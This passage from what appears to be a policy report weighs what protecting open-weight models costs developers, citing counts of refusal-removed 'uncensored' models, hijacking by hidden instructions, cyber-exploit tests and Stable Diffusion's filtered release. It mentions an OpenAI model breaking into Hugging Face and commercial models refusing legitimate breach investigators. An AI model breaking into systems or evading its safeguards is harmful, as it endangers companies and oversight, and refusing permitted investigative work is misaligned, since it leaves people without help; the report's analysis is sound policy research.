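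| Engineering effort | Labelled documents, a term list and a classifier | Two training stages, repeat runs and outside attacks | Staff time for either |
| Delay | A day and a half of filtering; a full retraining if the filter fails | Extra training and testing before release | Time lost in a commercial release |

The cost of filtering training data matters most for frontier models, but O'Brien and colleagues were working within a $476,000 computing contract, so they deliberately trained small models that could not compete with other open models of their size. Several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data by then, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Some of these companies may know what filtering costs at full scale, but outsiders can't tell from what they have published.

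### Publishing one version and withholding another

The filter mainly disadvantages people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons. A developer could serve them by publishing a model without the hazardous knowledge and offering a more knowledgeable version only to customers it has vetted. The virology laboratory would apply for access to that version.

The simplest way to do this is to train two complete models. O'Brien and colleagues did so with models of 6.9 billion weights, but they published both because neither was capable enough to be dangerous. For a frontier model, this would mean paying for the main training run twice, and few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to serve virologists.

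A cheaper way is to train the filtered model first, copy it, and continue training the copy on the documents that the filter removed, which would make up less than a tenth of the training text. This might not produce a model as capable in virology as one trained on all the documents from the start. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models used much the same procedure on a small scale, and it did not work well. But a developer would have far more text than the attack used, perhaps 40 billion tokens from a training set of this size.

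The most ambitious version produces both the public and the restricted model in one training run. The developer sets aside a module, a group of weights that can later be detached. Training on hazardous documents updates only the module, and training on ordinary documents updates the rest of the model. If this works, the dangerous knowledge collects in the module, which the developer removes before publishing the weights and reattaches for vetted customers. Cloud and colleagues introduced a technique of this kind, gradient routing, in 2024 and tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. That model is a tenth the size of the filtered models and far smaller than the ones companies release today. Nobody outside the companies can say how cleanly the knowledge would separate at frontier scale, or how much removing the module would degrade the public model.

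Withholding a module also works only while the module stays secret. If the developer gave the file to a vetted laboratory and someone leaked it, anyone could attach it to the public model, and the developer could not take it back. The developer could avoid this by running the complete model on its own servers, but the laboratory would then lose the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for models that stay on a company's servers, in which the company filters the model for everyone and gives trusted users access to a database of the hazardous papers, which the model can read as needed. This uses the same weakness that lets a misuser paste in a paper. With an open-weight model, the laboratory could do this itself, since it presumably already has the papers.

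### Which customers would notice

The biology filter probably wouldn't make the model less useful to the law firm, and would make it only slightly less useful to the hospital, especially with a looser threshold. The virology laboratory could supply its own papers, but a model without background knowledge of the field would be less useful for reading them than one with it, and the laboratory might well prefer a free model that has that knowledge.

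All three would notice the drawbacks of the published version of TAR before they had fine-tuned anything. Circuit breaking would barely affect the law firm and the hospital, but their own routine fine-tuning could remove the protection.

The premise that protection is expensive is therefore weak for a narrow filter but strong for the tamper-resistant training methods published so far. A company planning its next model can add a biology filter for about 1 percent of the training cost, if the small experiments are a fair guide. But if it finds only after training that its model can provide dangerous information, it is left with the methods that customers are most likely to reject.

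## What customers want from weights they can download

The commercial argument also assumes that some customers want what protection removes. That is true if even one virology laboratory does, so the argument's strength depends on how much revenue such customers bring. Most of the available evidence covers downloads and usage, which are poor guides to revenue but help show what people want.

### Four wants

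Some customers want a cheap model they can run on their own machines. Some want to fine-tune it for their own task, as the hospital does. Some want a model that refuses less, and a few want knowledge of the hazardous subject itself. A customer can have all of these goals at once, but narrow and broad protection interfere with different ones.

| What the customer wants | Narrow protection, such as a biology filter | Broad protection |
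|---|---|---|
| Low price and self-hosting | No effect | No effect, unless the model gets so much worse that the customer needs a bigger one |
| Fine-tuning for its own task | No obvious effect outside the blocked subject | Frustrates it if the weights resist new examples of every kind |
| Fewer refusals | No effect, since users can still remove them | Frustrates it if training makes refusals hard to remove |
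| Knowledge of a hazardous subject | Frustrates it by design | Frustrates it, often along with harmless knowledge |

Wanting fewer refusals is different from wanting hazardous knowledge, though people often treat them as the same, perhaps because removing an ordinary model's refusals satisfies both. Removing the refusals from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model would satisfy only the first. The model would then respond to any question about bioweapons, but its answers would still lack the relevant biology.

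The attacks in TamperBench overcame even refusals built to resist tampering, so for now a customer can probably reduce refusals in any open-weight model, including protected ones.

These differences determine *s*, the share of revenue that protection drives away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 100. Customers who only want a cheap private model bring in 70, those who need to fine-tune 20, those who want fewer refusals 8, and those who need hazardous biology 2. If a biology filter drives away everyone in the last group, *s* is 2 percent, and with *c* = 1 the developer needs a gain of more than 3. Training that also prevented fine-tuning and locked in the refusals would raise *s* to 30 percent and the threshold to 31.

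### Price and privacy

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla reports that cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing a model. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and developers may not want the same things as people who buy software, but neither Mozilla nor the developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of cost.

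*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, 2026), a Manhattan Institute brief, also attributes the success of Chinese open models largely to price. Any company with servers can host a public model, so competition pushes the price down toward the cost of computing.

Filtering a model's training data doesn't change how many weights it has, what it costs to run or how private it keeps a hospital's records. Tamper-resistant training could raise the running cost indirectly. If a protected model with 8 billion weights performs like a much smaller one, the customer has to pay to run a larger model to get the same work done.

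### How many businesses fine-tune

Good figures on how many businesses fine-tune models are scarce. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies in 2024 and reported that the companies had fine-tuned only 9 percent of the models they ran in production. That figure is two years old, covers closed models as well as open ones, and comes from an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

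Mozilla reports that 18 percent of 1,411 developers in the 2026 survey named difficulty with fine-tuning or customizing as a challenge. The figure was 22 percent in Western Europe and Israel and 11 percent in East Asia outside Greater China. These figures are only an indirect measure of how many developers fine-tune regularly, because they leave out people who fine-tuned a model without trouble and may include people who tried once and gave up.

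Download counts suggest that far more people rely on fine-tuning than do it themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) traced how the models on Hugging Face derive from one another and found that 21 percent of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning of an earlier model. Another 16 percent went to models whose makers had continued the original kind of training. But developers also fine-tune their own raw models before publishing them, so some of these downloads were probably of official versions rather than models customers had made. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, since an automated system that fetches the same file every night adds thirty downloads a month.

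Counts of the models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family vary widely. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Qwen had more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448 and was growing by about 180 to 210 a day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives.

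All of these counts include models that few people use. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and many derivatives are only compressed copies that fit on a laptop. The counts also miss some of the most valuable commercial work, because it is kept private. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records, for example, will not publish the result.

A method that hindered all fine-tuning might directly affect only a minority of paying customers, but it would also deprive other users of the versions that hobbyists and small companies make. Hugging Face reports that independent developers accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022. A company that gives its weights away so that others will build on them would lose much of the benefit it hoped for.

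### What people do with open models

The largest published study of usage seems at first to show that people choose open models to escape refusals. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Roleplay made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open models processed there in mid-to-late 2025, followed by programming at 15 to 20 percent. They suggest that roleplayers like open models partly because content filters constrain these models less.

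The roleplay category combines role-playing games, adult material and other creative dialogue, so it counts children's fantasy games and pornography together. Google's classification software assigned categories based on up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The sample was about 0.25 percent of prompts from customers who had agreed to share them for a discount. Closed models, despite their restrictions, handled 42 percent of roleplay tokens near the end of the period. Among Chinese open models, roleplay accounted for only about 33 percent of tokens, less than programming and technology combined.

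Hardly any of this roleplay ran on models modified to stop refusing. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found one such model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered in October 2025. Most roleplayers were apparently content with models more or less as their developers had published them. Some may have used prompts to get around refusals, but that requires no change to the weights.

Two of the five people who wrote the OpenRouter study work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the other three work for OpenRouter. The study doesn't cover anyone who runs a model privately, such as a hospital that chose open weights to keep its records on site. It is also becoming dated. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla, and their users may want different things from what enthusiasts wanted in 2025.

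### How many derivatives remove refusals

Counting the models that people have altered to refuse less is a more direct way to measure this demand. One common method is to find the pattern in a model's internal signals that accompanies refusal and edit the weights to suppress it. Another is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. The altered models are usually labeled "uncensored" by the people who make them, so they are fairly easy to find.

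Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for such labels and found 8,608 model pages by 9 September 2025, when the site hosted over 2 million models. To check the labels, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to some unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80 percent of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. But the search terms included "roleplay", so the 8,608 pages probably include models that nobody altered to remove refusals.

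Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained software on a small set of examples to recognize uncensored models and found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. The most downloaded, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral itself published without refusal training. The total therefore includes some models that never had refusals, as well as those that had them removed.

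Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at 10a Labs made the most recent count of uncensored models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to classify the results. They found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges with other models. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement.

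| Count | Models found | Compared with | Share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | 8,608 | Over 2 million models of all kinds | About 0.4 percent | Includes models labelled "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 11,598 | Over 700,000 language models | About 1.7 percent | Includes models that never had refusals |
| Garcia and colleagues, March 2026 | 12,182, of which 3,471 are originals | Over 2 million models of all kinds | About 0.6 percent | No human check of the sorting |

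None of these figures is exactly the share of *derivatives* that remove refusals, because the totals on the right include original models, and two of them also include speech and image systems. Garcia and colleagues identified 12,360 pages, including 178 datasets. Chinese models accounted for 38 percent of the pages, and Qwen accounted for 80 percent of those, or about 3,750. That is about 3.3 percent of the 113,000 Qwen derivatives Hugging Face counted in March, or 1.9 percent of the broader count of 200,000. The two organizations used different definitions, so this rough estimate shows only that refusal removal accounts for a few percent of published derivatives.

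Downloads tell a similar story. The models Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million recorded downloads between them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million.

These figures could understate the demand. Until recently, removing refusals took some knowledge of how a model works internally. In November 2025 a tool called Heretic made it possible with one command, and Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Part of that increase is because the models became easier to make, and many of the new ones may have few users. But the earlier counts leave out people who would have liked such a model in 2024 and couldn't make one.

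Sokhansanj found an exception in Microsoft's Phi models. The share of uncensored models built on Phi fell from 3.5 percent before March 2025 to 1.4 percent afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Over the same period, the share built on Qwen roughly doubled. Sokhansanj suspects that Microsoft's training made refusals harder to remove from Phi. If so, people who wanted fewer refusals switched to other models, much as the commercial argument predicts. But Phi may instead have become less popular overall.

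### Who wants fewer refusals, and who pays

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37 percent of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. GPT-5 classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for good or harm. An honest programmer might want an uncensored model for processing documents such as court files, because other models might refuse to read the ones about murder.

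A few companies sell uncensored models. Venice.ai paid the creator of a popular series of them to make one from a Mistral model, and Garcia and colleagues list one of Venice.ai's uncensored models at $0.20 per million input tokens. However, *s* measures the original developer's lost revenue, and people who download an altered copy from a stranger pay that developer nothing, so Mistral would lose little income if they left.

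The customers a developer would miss are businesses whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Hugging Face became one in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's experimental model broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and malicious programs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the commercial models refused because their providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

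The investigators replaced them with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines. They did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

This is good evidence that a legitimate business can want fewer refusals badly enough to change models in an emergency. Hall found a milder version of the same complaint among researchers. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who research defence, but that academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting it.

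The case is weaker evidence about tamper resistance. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 from Z.ai's own page and didn't mention fine-tuning it or removing its refusals first. If Z.ai had filtered bioweapons knowledge out of the training data, the investigators probably wouldn't have noticed. They needed a model that knew how cyberattacks work, was willing to discuss them and could run in-house. A tamper-resistant model could do all of that, unless cyberattacks were the subject its developer had chosen to block.

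The case is strong evidence against narrow protection in cybersecurity, where such protection may not be narrow at all. An investigator needs to understand the attacker's code, and a model that never learned about malicious code can't explain it. Tamper-resistant refusals would be little better. If a developer had locked in refusals as strict as the ones that blocked the investigators, the investigators could neither have used the model nor removed the refusals.

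People drew broader lessons from the case than it supports. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American models shouldn't be limited on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, called it dangerous to rely on closed models during an attack. But in its own account of the breach, the company said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised having a capable model tested and ready before an attack.

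### Demand for hazardous knowledge

There is far less evidence on how many customers want the knowledge that a biology filter removes. The kinds of project that Garcia and colleagues name do not include biology, but they do include 257 cybersecurity projects and another nine devoted to generating malware. Programmers on GitHub are not representative of virologists, but this suggests that a developer would lose fewer customers by filtering biology than by filtering cybersecurity.

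A small group of customers can still bring in substantial revenue, and drug companies have more to spend than roleplayers. Their loss would depend less on the hazardous material than on how much ordinary biology the filter removes along with it, so a company that sells to laboratories would have good reason to pay for the more careful filter.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Image generation provides an early market test, because one company removed a class of content from a popular open model while the previous version remained free. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, a month after the start-up Runway had released version 1.5. Stability trained the new model on images collected by LAION, a German non-profit, after using LAION's classifier to remove sexual material. It set a very low threshold, discarding any image to which the classifier gave more than a 10 percent chance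 of being unsafe.

Many users were furious. They complained that the model made worse pictures of people, could no longer produce nudes, and no longer responded as they expected when they added a favorite artist's name to a prompt. The usual example was the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose name had appeared in a huge number of prompts.

Stability had also changed the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the words of a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Version 1.5 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and captions it never published. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, trained on LAION's public collection. If an encoder's training data rarely paired an artist's name with that artist's work, typing the name will do little, even if the image model itself trained on hundreds of the paintings. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability, said the company had not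 filtered out artists. The trouble with artists' names therefore came mostly from the encoder, although people blamed the protection.

Version 2.1 followed in December and helps separate the effects of the two changes, because it kept the new encoder but relaxed the filter. Stability continued training the 2.0 model, and for most of the additional steps it discarded an image only if the classifier was at least 98 percent sure the image was unsafe. Stability said the original filter had removed so many pictures of people that people had become harder to generate. The biology filter had a similar fault.

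Stability reported better anatomy in 2.1, and since the encoder hadn't changed, the improvement must have come from the looser filter or the additional training. Nobody published a proper test, which would have required training four models, one for each combination of encoder and filtered or unfiltered images.

Relaxing the filter didn't win the users back. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote in December 2023, a year after 2.1, that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit images. Many people with no interest in explicit images also stayed with 1.5. They had built up prompts, tools and fine-tuned versions for it, and add-ons made for the old encoder generally didn't work with the new one. Downloads are hard to compare cleanly because Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for 1.5 in August 2024 and users turned to copies on other accounts.

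The case supports the commercial argument, though less strongly than people sometimes suppose. Customers stayed with a free, less restricted model when a developer removed something they wanted. But some stayed because of the encoder, their existing tools, or the damage the filter had done to ordinary pictures of people, and the number who stayed because of nudity alone is unknown. We also can't assume that customers would react the same way to a biology filter, since far more people want pictures of naked bodies than want help with viruses.

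Stability's SDXL, released in July 2023, used OpenAI's encoder alongside a new OpenCLIP one and was much more popular with users than Stable Diffusion 2.0. In June 2024 the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which became notorious for generating mangled bodies, and many users again blamed filtering. Two months later Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability researchers, released Flux, and much of the community switched to it.

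Demand for sexual images hasn't gone away. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics investigated the most widely used image tools on Hugging Face and set up tools of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those, or about 61 percent of the total, sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. Free tools with few restrictions attract people whom other services turn away, so these figures don't represent image generation as a whole.

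A reputable company would not mind losing most of those people as customers. Its commercial risk is that honest users will leave because the filter has made the model worse at something else. Black Forest Labs took that risk in 2025, when it filtered several categories of sexual material from the training data of FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, and published the weights.

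## How far unprotected models can replace a protected one

People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could go back to version 1.5, which was free and did what they wanted. Both arguments against a protected release assume that a protected language model would face a rival like that. This could be true for only some users, because a free model that suits a law firm may be much worse at writing malware.

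### General ability and price

The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on an Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. In August 2026 the best open-weight models were within a few points of the leading closed ones, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 63 | $2.34 |
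| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 61 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 60 | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 60 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 53 | $0.44 |

GLM-5.3 cost less than a third as much per task as Opus 5, but open models aren't always cheaper. Grok 4.6 cost the same as Kimi K3 and scored a point higher.

DeepSeek competes mainly on price. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

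Customers who want an open model from outside China have fewer highly capable choices, and even Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors expect less profit from a model whose weights are free.

A lead among open-weight models can also be short. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and less than three weeks later Z.ai announced a model that matched it, though Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing. If K3 had been protected, its customers would soon have had an unprotected model that was just as good.

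### How far open models trail closed ones

A leading closed laboratory would have longer before unprotected models matched its own. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. AISI also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

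The gap in general ability seems similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But these estimates cover models only up to June. AISI cautions that they don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

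Suppose a closed laboratory published a protected model six months before any equally capable unprotected model was available for free, and earned its revenue evenly over a year. Suppose also that customers who provide 40 percent of that revenue would switch to the free model, but only once it came out. The laboratory would lose that 40 percent for only half the year, so *s* would be 20 percent. With *R* = 100 and *c* = 1, the gain it needs from protection would fall from 41 to 21.

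This is probably too generous, because some of Stable Diffusion's users preferred an older model that had what they wanted. A laboratory that far ahead can also charge high prices for private access, so its *H*, the amount it would earn by keeping the weights private, may be so large that it has little reason to publish a model of any kind.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The lag in months is a poor guide to how large the gap can be on a particular dangerous task. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful exploit it could. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

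Kimi K3 achieved that on none of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 on average. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. (The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.)

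The institutes measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their external safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model whose safeguards block the request, so the gap between 0 and 20 overstates what the criminal gives up by using the free model.

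It is a better guide to what would happen if someone published weights as capable as those closed models. Users could then run the weights without the external safeguards. In July, K3 could not have replaced such a model for someone who wanted working exploits for Chrome. Unprotected models would therefore have been far from a full replacement, and misusers would have had a strong reason to try to break the model's protection.

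GLM-5.3 narrowed this gap within weeks. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, the benchmark built on those 41 flaws. The earlier scores were 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 78.0 percent for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. It had trained the model to find flaws, but had not set out to more than double its score at exploiting them.

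### Equal for a customer, unequal for a misuser

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have the same score on the Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher on ExploitBench. If Moonshot had protected K3 or Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3, a law firm could have switched to the unprotected model without much trouble. Someone writing exploits would have preferred GLM-5.3 anyway, so they would have had to accept a much weaker tool only if GLM-5.3 were the protected model.

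The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. If the model supplying the answers usually refuses to write exploits, the new model would presumably have few examples to learn from.

A free model can also be good enough for a misuser and poor for a customer. CAISI tested models on PortBench, which measures how well they rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two scored 90.4 and 90.9. A software company would notice the difference between these models immediately, but someone asking about biology might not. (Multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of how much a model would help with a weapon, and scores this high may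 hide real differences.)

Suppose Anthropic published Opus 4.8 with the hazardous biology filtered out. A software company would find DeepSeek V4 Pro a poor substitute, but for a bioweapons project it might be more useful than the protected model. The misuser only needs a model that has the knowledge the developer removed, even if it is worse at other things.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a free model, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

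Cost also matters to people who misuse models. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the simulated network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek didn't get as far on average, but an attacker with many poorly defended targets may only need to succeed occasionally.

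### Why some buyers would not switch

Some honest customers won't use a Chinese model even if it is free and better. Open weights remove part of their objection, because a hospital that runs GLM on its own servers sends no records to China. Li Zixuan, product director at GLM's developer, Z.ai, said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market at all because "people just don't accept your API", meaning access through Z.ai's own servers (interview quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

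Other buyers worry about security risks such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent that reads it work for the attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When it used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A cautious buyer could reasonably prefer an American model on this evidence. But hijacking doesn't require changing the weights, so a tamper-resistant model might be just as easy to hijack.

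Licences matter mostly to companies that host models for others. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Kimi K3 came with a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and Alibaba want a share of the revenue when outside companies run their latest large models for customers. A hospital that rents K3 from an American host may therefore be paying Moonshot indirectly.

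Webster estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many customers will have to pay a host to run them. A hospital without that hardware needs a host that will keep the model running and provide support when it breaks. It may stay with a supplier it trusts even if another model is slightly better.

The hospital also has to consider the next model, because it may have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests for each new version. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 private, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8's top version. American supply has been unreliable too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two strongest models, and the company withdrew them for everyone, as Lawfare recounts. A protected open-weight model at least could not be withdrawn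 from customers who already had it.

It is hard to say how many buyers would refuse a Chinese model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the share of newly published fine-tuned and adapted models built on Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. The people who made those models evidently accept Chinese weights. People who refuse Chinese weights made at most the other 31 percent, and the real share is smaller because some of those models are built on other Chinese models.

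Suppose protection would otherwise drive away customers who provide 10 percent of a developer's revenue, but 31 percent of them stay because they won't use a Chinese alternative. The developer then loses 6.9 percent. With *R* = 100 and *c* = 1, the gain it needs falls from 11 to 7.9, which helps but doesn't change the decision much. The effect could be larger if the reluctant customers are mostly banks, hospitals and ministries, which spend more than hobbyists and publish less of what they make.

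It could also be smaller, because these customers can choose an unprotected model from Amazon or Mistral. Distrust of China helps a protected American model only to the extent that the other non-Chinese models are worse or harder to get.

### Whether China will keep publishing

If the Chinese government stopped companies from publishing weights, protected models would face much less competition from free ones. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, describes options that went as far as barring public release.

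On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as well as agents that serve defence and critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of those that discover vulnerabilities. A general model like GLM-5.3 can find vulnerabilities as well as write ordinary software, so a strict reading of such a rule could cover its successors.

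The draft treats open source leniently. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the exemption doesn't settle whether a company may publish its next model, and exporters would still need a licence under the simplified process. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites and programming interfaces, so a company that found licensing troublesome could stop publishing weights and keep selling access abroad.

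In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft more cautiously, as a potential policy shift. Chinese legal scholars have also proposed restrictions. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal under which developers would register basic models, submit frontier models for security assessment and generally keep the most sensitive models closed. Another scholar wants to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities.

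Companies might also stop releasing open models for their own reasons. Webster thinks Alibaba probably withheld its best Qwen 3.6 model to draw customers to its large cloud business. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a prediction that Chinese laboratories won't be able to afford to give away models that are expensive to train.

The releases are also likely to continue. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, and publishing weights lets others run and improve their models. Domestic chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a public model. Government offices and banks can run one offline without relying on a supplier that might cut them off. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing counts this independence as a security benefit, so open weights are less of a concession than they might seem.

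Webster adds that Beijing could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but allowed all three. The government may also expect American laboratories to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a Chinese release. That reasoning would support continuing to publish models until something went badly wrong.

Companies kept publishing models after the draft appeared. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later. A complete ban therefore looks unlikely soon. Restrictions on the few most capable models seem much more plausible, especially if those models are good at cyberattacks.

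Beijing could also respond by requiring protection. Webster points out that officials worried about biological weapons could turn to data filtering instead of banning open weights. Chinese models would then be both free and protected, and an American developer that filtered out the same material would no longer lose customers to them because of the filtering.

Even if every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available to customers and misusers. Most customers would gradually lose interest as newer models improved. A misuser who wanted established facts about pathogens would have less reason to switch, because those facts go out of date more slowly than a coding assistant does. Skilled users could also keep improving the old models by fine-tuning them, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, though few have Z.ai's computers or staff.

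## What a developer gains, and how three have decided

Even with free rivals, a developer could still benefit overall from protecting its model if the gain *b* exceeded *c* + *sR*. In the earlier examples, a biology filter that lost the developer 2 to 5 percent of its revenue needed a gain of 3 to 6 on revenue of 100. Whether a gain that large is realistic depends partly on how a company earns money from a model it gives away.

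### How free weights earn money

Many publishers sell access to the model on their own servers. Z.ai charges $18 to $168 a month for coding subscriptions, and programmers can instead pay $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Publishing the weights advertises the service but lets other hosts undercut it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, who called Z.ai's commercial footing "completely unsustainable" and expected heavier use by AI agents to increase its losses.

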